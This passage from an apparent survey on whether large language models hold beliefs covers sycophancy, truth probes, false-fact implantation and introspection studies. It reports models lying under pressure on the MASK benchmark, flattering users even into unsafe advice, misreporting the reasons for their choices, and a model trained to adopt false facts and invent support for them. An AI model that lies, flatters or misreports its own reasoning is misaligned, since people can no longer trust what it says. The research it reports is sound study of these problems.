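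Giving way can be reasonable, because a user's objection is some evidence of a mistake. Suppose that users object to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If a model was 95 per cent confident, its odds of being right were 19 to 1 before the objection and are 19 × (0.1/0.8), or about 2.4 to 1, afterwards. Its confidence should fall to about 70 per cent, and it should keep its answer. A model that was only 60 per cent confident should fall to about 16 per cent and change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) studies sycophancy in this way, by comparing the change in a model's stated probabilities with the change that Bayes' rule would justify.

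Pal and colleagues scored models from −1 to +1 on whether they kept their answers more often under challenge when they were more confident. This didn't require assuming how often a model should keep its answers. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when the researchers read its confidence from the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", so its confidence had almost no connection with how it responded to a challenge. On short factual questions, it was more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was.

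A low score suggests that whether the model gives way depends on something other than the strength of its belief. But it could also mean that the measure of confidence is bad. Llama scored 0.59 when the researchers instead measured its confidence by asking it the same question 100 times and counting how often it gave the same answer.

### Pressure to say something false

In the experiments on giving way, the user only disagrees with the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examines what models do when they have some reason to state a falsehood. A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions, and this one has about 1,500 examples. Each concerns a fact that researchers can check and includes a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it.

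A prompt in this style might tell the assistant that it speaks for a plant nursery that needs to sell surplus foxgloves, then have a parent ask whether the plants are safe. Separately, the researchers would ask neutrally whether foxgloves are poisonous. They asked the neutral question three times and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief. If the neutral answers were consistent but contradicted what the model had said under pressure, the researchers counted that earlier statement as a lie.

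This method separates honesty from accuracy. Under it, a model counts as lying only if it changes its answer under pressure, so a model that calls foxgloves harmless both with and without pressure is wrong but not lying.

Among the ten leading models in their main comparison, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the relation between honesty and training compute may last longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to developers' design decisions. If they are right, a model can become better informed without its assertions becoming a better guide to what it would say when nothing was at stake.

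Some of these answers may not be lies. Lying requires an intention to mislead, which Ren and colleagues build into the scenarios but don't check for in the model. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark's six kinds of prompt include direct requests for disinformation and partial drafts that already contain falsehoods, which the model has to continue. A model that complies may be acting like a ghostwriter, who doesn't deceive the client, though the text may deceive others. Complying could still be wrong, but it tells us little about what the ghostwriter believes.

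The neutral question also has its own pressures, because raters reward accurate answers to plain factual questions. A consistent neutral answer could therefore reflect another inclination to assent rather than a belief. The indirect questions make this less likely but don't rule it out. The neutral answer would be a better standard for judging what the model says under pressure if we checked that it also predicts the model's decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did with stated probabilities.

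### Deference, role-play or no belief

Suppose Nora insists that foxgloves are harmless, and the assistant agrees. It might still believe they are poisonous but be deferring to her. It might be treating the conversation as fiction, or as a job that requires it to say such things. Or it might never have had a belief about foxgloves, so agreeing didn't require it to abandon or hide one. We can't tell which is true from the changed answer alone, but we can ask further questions to find out.

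A tester can first ask about foxgloves in new conversations, without mentioning Nora's opinion. A model with no belief should give answers that vary with the wording, and should agree with whichever side the tester takes. A model that was deferring or playing a part should keep answering "poisonous".

A model that keeps affirming the same sentence may only have memorised it, so *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses questions about neighbouring facts to estimate whether a belief is structured or isolated. To test the belief that foxgloves are poisonous, one might ask whether *Digitalis* is safe for children, or which organ the poison affects. Suppose a model with a structured belief would answer each of five such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a model that had only memorised the sentence would do so half the time. If the answers are independent, five correct ones are (0.9/0.5)⁵,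 or about 19, times as likely from a structured belief. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should then be about 95 per cent sure that the belief is structured.

Deference and role-play look alike on these questions, so the tester has to change what causes them. Deference depends on what the user says. If Nora says instead that she is terrified of foxgloves, a deferential assistant will probably exaggerate the danger, and if she expresses no opinion, it will have nothing to defer to. An assistant playing the nursery's spokesman is following its assigned role, so it should keep calling foxgloves safe whatever the customer thinks, and stop when someone tells it the exercise is over and asks for the facts.

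| Why the assistant agreed | Neutral question in a new conversation | What should change its answer under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| It was deferring to Nora | "Poisonous", with good answers about related facts | Nora taking the other side |
| It was playing a part | "Poisonous", with good answers about related facts | Ending or changing the part |
| It had no belief | Varies with the wording, with patchy answers about related facts | Almost any push, in either direction |

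The assistant may also have changed its mind, perhaps because it took Nora for a botanist. A new conversation can't reveal this, since nothing Nora said carries over. The tester has to stay in the same conversation and find a decision that depends on the fact but gives the assistant no reason to please Nora. For instance, Nora might mention later that her nephew has just chewed a foxglove leaf. If the assistant tells her to call a poison centre at once, it was still treating foxgloves as dangerous when it agreed that they were harmless. If it tells her not to worry, its agreement has also affected its safety advice, which is a much more serious problem than flattery.

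## Looking inside a model: probes and implanted facts

Every check so far relies on asking the assistant for a second answer to interpret the first. Researchers can also record the numbers an LLM computes while producing an answer and look for a pattern that marks claims as true. This is the obvious next step for anyone who thinks of beliefs as stored representations.

### How a truth probe works

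An LLM converts each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates the list in a series of stages called *layers*. One large version of Meta's Llama has 8,192 activations for each word at each layer. Information passes only from earlier words to later ones, so if the model works out whether a sentence is true, the result should appear in the activations at the end of the sentence.

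A *probe* is a separate and much smaller program that receives some of these activations but never sees the sentence. To train one to detect truth, researchers:

1. collect hundreds or thousands of statements and label each one true or false;
2. feed the statements to the LLM and record the activations for the last word at a chosen layer;
3. adjust the probe until its output is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones;
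4. test it on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

The simplest probes multiply each activation by a fixed number, then add the results and a constant to get a score s. They output 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has only two activations per word, and training gives the probe multipliers of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. If the activations for "Foxgloves are poisonous" are 1.5 and 0.5, s is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the output is about 0.88. If those for "Foxgloves are harmless" are 0.2 and 0.9, s is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1 and the output is about 0.27. The multipliers define a direction, called a *truth direction* because moving the activations along it raises the output.

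Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are considering. The probe is trained to match the labels, and nothing in the procedure makes its output match the LLM's own confidence, so an output of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that the LLM's credence is 0.88.

### What happened when the statements said "not"

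Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probes did fairly well on the unseen subjects, which suggested that they were detecting something general.

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, rebuilt the probes for another model, LLaMA 30b, and at first got similar results. The statements contained no negations, so they added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on common facts then fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

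A probe that ignored the word "not" and was right about 80 per cent of the original statements would be right about only 20 per cent of their negations, much worse than chance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, mention later work by Bürger and colleagues that may explain the in-between figure. That work found two truth directions in LLMs, a general one and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

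Suppose true statements score +1 and false ones −1 along the general direction, while the other direction gives the same scores for affirmative statements but swaps the signs for negated ones. Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements equally well, so a probe trained only on those might add the two. True affirmative statements would then score 2 and false ones −2. But true and false negated statements would both score 0 (1 − 1 and −1 + 1), so the probe couldn't tell them apart.

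Collin Burns and his colleagues had trained probes without labels, using pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". They required only that the two outputs add up to about 1 and that neither be near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30b, the probes met both requirements almost perfectly but were right between 50 and 57 per cent of the time. A probe can meet the requirements without any information about truth, for example by outputting 1 for sentences that contain "not" and 0 for the rest.

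Adding negations to the training statements removes one such shortcut, but many others remain. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and settled truths also tend to be easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked common opinion would do very well on these statements. But it would also classify the popular myth "Bulls are enraged by the colour red" as true, and it wouldn't help with disputed questions, where people would most like to know what a model believes.

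Probes have improved since then. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that classifies unambiguous statements with 94 per cent accuracy. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one set of statements could work on others. One of the two researchers reported in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* that this transfer seems better in larger models.

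A more powerful probe has a different problem: it might work out the answer itself from information in the activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that one such probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with only 32 per cent for a simple probe of the kind described above. As a check, the researchers trained the powerful probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because random labels give even a powerful probe nothing to learn.

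### Four criteria for a belief-like pattern

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test can identify a belief inside a model. They propose four criteria that a pattern of activations can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the pattern to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. The reason is that true beliefs are supposed to help explain why LLMs perform so well. Tests should start with simple questions, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. The pattern that Burns's method found in LLaMA 30b fails this criterion because it was right only about half the time.

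*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another, however a tester words the claims. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. The method should also work on combined claims, such as two joined by "and". Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this criterion because they did not work reliably on sentences containing "not".

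*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A pattern that marked truths about numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model might track truth piecemeal, but if nobody could predict where to look for the next belief, saying that the model had a representation of truth would be of little use.

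*Use* requires the model to rely on the pattern when producing its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the pattern for false statements. A model that relies on this pattern should now give worse advice, perhaps recommending the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella, the pattern carries information that researchers can read but the model doesn't seem to use.

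In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria, probing both a model's overall activations and its individual *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. They found strong accuracy in large models. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that held across topics, so uniformity depended on how the researchers trained the probe. They conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

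Other work from the same year gives less support for uniformity and use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the Ring. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. The researchers then asked a Llama model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time with an invented user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer. Given one of these answers and one where the model had held firm, a probe ranked the two correctly only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

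If the assistant agrees with Nora that foxgloves are harmless, a probe trained on ordinary facts would give her almost no evidence about whether the assistant still represents them as poisonous. Ying and colleagues could only build a probe that worked on everything by including examples of flattery in its training.

The poor transfer is partly due to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the flattery cases in versions of two Llama models that hadn't yet had this training, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the finished assistants. Ying and colleagues suggest that this training moves flattery away from other falsehoods in the model's representations, which might help explain why assistants flatter more.

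They also tested use. Shifting activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The most general direction does best on uniformity but did badly on use, since shifting activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse. This needn't contradict Mendozza and Søgaard, because a shift can reliably change what a model does without improving its answers.

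### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

When a model says foxgloves are poisonous, its belief, if it has one, matches both the training text and the facts, so it is hard to tell which of the three a probe has detected. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, avoided this problem by implanting false facts in models and testing whether the models believed them or only repeated them. They measured *belief depth*, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training.

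They used 24 false facts, in four groups of decreasing plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
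- glaring errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, when it really weakens with the square of the distance.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was *prompting*. Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective. The second was *direct editing*, which alters selected weights so that a phrase like "the best temperature for baking cakes" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*, which trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks, news stories and academic papers, written as if the fact were true. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to mention the fact when nobody had asked about it.

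The first test was whether the model used the fact when it was only indirectly relevant. For the cake example, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The budget question included nothing about cakes or temperatures, but hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that took 450°F to be normal should budget for more repairs. Direct editing mostly failed, often getting one consequence of a fact into the model without the others. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except with some of the glaring errors.

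The second test was whether the fact survived a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it really believed. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and they had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted facts often didn't survive these challenges, but facts from synthetic documents usually did, and the model sometimes tried to convince its opponent of them.

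Longer reasoning made little difference to how well the facts implanted through documents held up. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of these facts and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little incentive to criticise what they already believe, so the result may reflect how models reason more than how deeply they believe.

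Helton and Flores both require a believer to be able to change her mind, so a model that defended 450°F against every possible argument would be a worse candidate for belief than one that eventually gave way. The useful comparison is with facts the model learned in the ordinary way. If it gives up 450°F about as readily as it would give up the boiling point of water, the implanted fact is as firm as a belief should be.

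### Probes on the implanted facts

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues looked at the model's activations. They first trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false, whether the implanted facts came from a prompt or from documents.

In a harder test, they used synthetic documents to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 true facts that the model had not needed to learn this way. They gave an *adversarial probe* the truth about 59 of these 60 subjects during training, then had it classify statements about the remaining one. If any single direction separated the implanted falsehoods from everything true, this procedure should have found it. They included the 20 implanted truths so that the probe could not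 succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

| Test | Facts given in a prompt | Facts from synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Use in tasks and distant inferences | Usually pass | Usually pass |
| Survival under challenge | Often fail | Usually pass, except for some glaring errors |
| Standard probe | Usually pass | Usually pass, except for the most glaring errors |
| Adversarial probe | Fail | Pass only for the most plausible facts |

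Prompted facts probably pass the first test and fail the second because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model can use 450°F as a premise, but it still has everything it learned about cakes in training, which can contradict that figure. An oven program or a maintenance budget requires only the premise. Telling the model to say what it really believes gives it no new evidence about cakes but changes the purpose of the answer. The same check separated acceptance from belief in people, and by that standard the prompted model had accepted 450°F, much as the woman planning her house accepted the highest estimate.

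Plausibility matters because some falsehoods conflict with far more of what a model has learned. A model has no record of what Indonesia did after its training data ended, so the new documents don't contradict anything it learned. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with nearly everything written about astronomy, because under it a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling into the sun or out into space, and 40,000 documents can't outweigh all of that writing. The adversarial probe missed every false event from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it, but caught the less plausible facts.

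The model with the false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but then correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. If a person did this, Schwitzgebel would probably call it in-between belief. Whether the model believes the law depends on which of the two tasks it is doing.

A probe's success in separating the implanted facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe and found that it responded partly to whether a statement resembled a hypothetical and how normal it seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that difference. A person can likewise remember being astonished by a fact and still believe it completely. A probe's failure doesn't prove belief either, since a more complicated probe might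 find a difference that no single direction reveals.

### One model for thousands of false facts

Implanting facts with synthetic documents requires a separate round of training for each new set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any false fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document. They then gave the model facts that had not appeared in its training.

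The main measure was the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. Qwen3-8B, the small starting model, scored 0.09 on simple questions because it nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with a fact. The share rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model also invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated.

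When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up the fact more often with the new method than with training on documents about that fact alone. The new method also did worst on events after the model's training data ended, which had been the easiest facts to implant with documents. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knows nothing else about these events, so it attributes the fact to the prompt.

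However, the new method did less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The researchers measured how likely models were to call something real or fictional, testing them on real things, well-known fictions such as Hogwarts, and invented names. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling these apart, while the model that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability. An implanted fact may therefore seem deeply believed partly because the training has made the model less able to recognise what is made up, which none of the three tests of belief depth would detect.

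### Behaviour first, or activations first?

Friedman and Duede think it is a mistake for researchers to start with activations. A pattern representing a premise that an LLM merely accepted could be fairly coherent, turn up across many subjects and guide the model's output, so it would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria about as well as a belief would. To tell the two apart, an observer has to vary the practical stakes and the evidence and see what the model does, as they would with a person.

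Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Biologists first have to see birds flying, and notice that they do it by flapping their wings, before they can ask what feathers contribute. For an LLM, Friedman and Duede would vary its instructions, the kinds of requests it gets, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on before asking which activations explain the results.

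The prompted facts support them. The standard probe classified the 450°F claim as true, and its output did not indicate that the model would drop the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues learned that from the model's behaviour. The adversarial probe did separate prompted facts from real knowledge, but without the behavioural results it would have been hard to know which probe to trust.

The usual reply is that behaviour can't separate belief from good imitation. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of an LLM that interviews job applicants and justifies its recommendations. It might offer respectable reasons for choices that really depended on race or gender, and people who read only the reasons would have trouble telling. Friedman and Duede could answer that changing only the applicants' race would expose the bias. That test would often work, but only when someone already suspects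 what to vary.

Sutradhar and Roger's experiment is a harder case. They trained their model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without ever mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose, and on some tests it matched models trained on documents about the fact. But this training rewarded almost the same behaviour that the researchers were using as evidence of belief. They acknowledge that a high score might therefore mean only that the model had learned not to mention the prompt.

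So they also used a *Jacobian lens*, a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while the model was producing text based on the fact. A false fact in the prompt led to many such words in the original model, but to no more than a true fact did in the trained models.

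This result counts as evidence because the researchers had tried the lens on easier cases. It detected falsity in the original model, which usually wouldn't adopt the fact as its own, and in models trained on one false fact when they were shown a different one. People came to trust thermometers in a similar way, after early makers checked them against what anyone could feel, and later trusted them over their own skin. Friedman and Duede seem right that behaviour has to come first, in the sense that an internal measure must be checked against it. But once the measure has passed such checks, it can be evidence against what a model's behaviour suggests when training has made that behaviour unreliable.

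The lens shows no sign that this model represents the fact as false, yet the model gives the fact up under pressure more readily than one trained on documents about it. Both can be true, because someone can drop a claim without having secretly rejected it. For example, a pupil who has just read something in a textbook, and has no other opinion on the subject, may abandon it as soon as a confident adult tells her the book is wrong.

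## What a model's reports about itself show

Researchers need special access to record a model's activations, but anyone can ask a model what it believes. If Nora asks her assistant whether it believes that foxgloves are poisonous, it will probably reply, "Yes, I believe they are." It isn't obvious that this reply gives her any more information than the statement "Foxgloves are poisonous" would.

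### What "I believe" could add

The transparency method explains why the longer reply may add nothing. People often answer "Do you believe it?" by considering whether it is true, and a model could do something similar. The same process that leads it to answer "poisonous" when asked about the plant could lead it to answer "I believe they are poisonous" when asked about itself. The report would then be as reliable as the original answer, so if the assistant had called foxgloves harmless to please Nora, it would also say it believed they were.

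When a person says "I believe", listeners get some idea of how that person will act. If Nora says she believes her brother will repay her, her mother expects her to count on the money. A model's report about its beliefs would be useful in the same way if it indicated how the model will behave, such as whether it will leave poisonous foxgloves off a planting list or stand by its answer when a user objects.

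A model could report that it believes something without any access to its own states, because its training text contains many statements by people about what they believe, and a good deal of writing about AI systems. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the usual kind of network behind LLMs) because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own structure.

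Alternatively, the report could depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. Lindsey adds that this influence must run inside the model. A model's report that it is thinking about bread wouldn't meet this condition if the model had inferred it from reading three paragraphs it had already written about bread, as any other reader could.

Models' explanations of their answers often seem to come from general ideas about what a good explanation looks like. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct option always came first in the examples given to models. The models then favoured the first option but generally gave other reasons for choosing it, much like the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right.

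### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

An outsider who has seen enough of a model's behaviour could describe it as accurately as the model itself does, so an accurate self-report doesn't by itself show that the model has inside information. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) therefore compared each model with an outsider. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama and tested both models on new sets of prompts.

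Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o's. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

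Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, working out internally what it would reply and then reading off the second character. This gives Llama an advantage over outsiders, because only Llama computes its replies. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model could do this without representing anything about its own states. It would be attending to the prompt, as Nora attends to her brother when she uses the transparency method.

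Models lost their advantage at predicting themselves on the task that matters most for belief, when Binder and colleagues trained them to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change their answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. So if Nora wants to know whether her assistant will keep its answer about foxgloves when questioned, another model trained to predict the assistant might be as good a source as the assistant itself.

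Most later tests have had similar results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) compared 21 models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities they gave to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a very similar model's.

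*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes how a model's report about itself can seem introspective when it isn't. After writing a "crazy" sentence on request, a model tends to report a high *temperature* (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words), whatever the real setting. Another model that reads the same sentence can guess the temperature just as well.

### Naming the reason for a choice

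Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models can name what drives their choices. They gave models two options, each graded low, medium or high on four attributes, and asked them to choose an option and name the single most important attribute. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice required a trade-off. In the drugs version, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients after five years. An answer might be "A. Safety." Other versions were about public policy and software.

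Freedman and Toni used four models, each with and without extended reasoning. For each one, they fitted a regression to its choices in 400 problems per subject, and tested the regression on another 100. They coded the grades as −1, 0 and 1, and called option A's grade minus option B's grade d. The regression was

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Each β is the weight that the model's past choices imply for one attribute, and β × d is how far that attribute pushes the model towards A. The inferred reason for the choice is the attribute that pushes most strongly towards the option the regression predicts.

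Suppose a model's past choices imply weights of 1 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.4 for adherence and 0.3 for durability, and β₀ is zero. Drug A has high efficacy and drug B has low efficacy, so d is 2 and efficacy adds 2 to A's total. A is also one grade better on durability, which adds 0.3, but one grade worse on both safety and adherence, which subtracts 1.2. The total is 1.1, so the regression gives the model a 75 per cent chance of choosing A. If the model chooses A and names durability as the decisive attribute, the regression has predicted the choice, but the model's stated reason doesn't match the inferred one, which is efficacy.

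| Subject | Regression predicted the choice | Named attribute matched the inferred one |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The models' choices were far from random. The regression predicted them better than a rule that gave all four attributes equal weight. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, models named that attribute as decisive in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

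Freedman and Toni call this pattern *superficial belief*, following Schwitzgebel's superficialism about belief. The model chooses as if it had certain priorities, at least within this kind of problem, but can only partly report them. The prompt sets the goal, so we can read these priorities as opinions about what achieves it, for instance that efficacy does more than durability for patients after five years. Freedman and Toni don't show that such an opinion affects anything else the model does, so superficial belief falls well short of strict belief.

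The gap between 80.4 and 61.0 per cent overstates how often models misreport their reasons. In about a fifth of cases, the regression predicted the option the model had rejected, so it inferred a reason for that option. A model that gave a sensible reason for its actual choice would count as a mismatch. Such cases could account for about half of the mismatches. In others, the top two attributes had nearly equal influence. When Freedman and Toni inferred the reason from the option the model had actually chosen, the attribute the model named differed from the inferred one in 42 per cent of the cases where the top two attributes were closest in influence, but in only 11 per cent of those where they were furthest apart.

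Some of the mismatches seem to be real errors. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the inferred one, and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the named attribute. The inferred attribute was therefore usually the better guide to what affected the model's choice.

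None of this shows that the models were lying or that they had no beliefs, since people also misidentify their reasons. The matches don't show that the models had access to their own reasons, either. Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. These scores matched the inferred attribute 61.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the reasons the models gave when choosing. A model could match it that often just by having a general opinion about what matters in a drug.

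*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reduces this problem by training models to make choices using arbitrary weights, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. The weights that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the ones that guided their choices. Further training in accurate reporting raised both correlations to about 0.75. This is better evidence of self-knowledge, although the models may have been recalling something stored during training rather than monitoring their choices. That might be good enough for reporting a standing belief, since people also know many of their own opinions from memory.

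### Whether models know what they know

A model that reports believing something should ideally also know whether it is likely to be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for this information by training probes on a model's activations while it read a question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then trained other probes to predict the first model's correctness from a different model's activations.

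At first, the outside probes did about as well as the inside ones. But different models tend to find the same questions easy. On factual questions, one model's success or failure matched another's about 80 per cent of the time, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

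This makes sense if factual answers depend on what each model has memorised, whereas the difficulty of a sum is visible in the question. The result suggests that a model has a little private information about whether it has memorised a fact. But the probes read this information directly from the activations, so the result doesn't show that a model uses it when it reports its confidence to a user.

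In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested reports of belief more directly. They gave models questions with a false suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York. They translated the models' activations into text to measure how strongly each answer, "Paris" or "New York", was present while the model reasoned. They then sorted the strengths into three groups, showed the model some examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. Models often did well above chance, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took this as a sign that models can monitor their own beliefs.

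Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation. They trained a classifier on only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", without any of the model's activations. It was right 48 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 54 per cent for the models. The labels may partly reflect how common the names are, since models recall facts about familiar places more easily. A model could therefore label its "beliefs" correctly from the question alone.

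### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the model's activations but not the words of the prompt. He recorded the model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stands for bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

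At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have noticed the word in its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its reports.

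Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice blindness studies, in which people defended answers they hadn't given. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident, but tended to accept it as intentional if he had also injected the pattern for bread into its activations before that point. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended partly on the model's earlier activations.

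In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test for injected thoughts on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of trials and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. In 29 per cent of trials at one setting they examined closely, an injection also led Qwen to claim that it felt as though it had hands.

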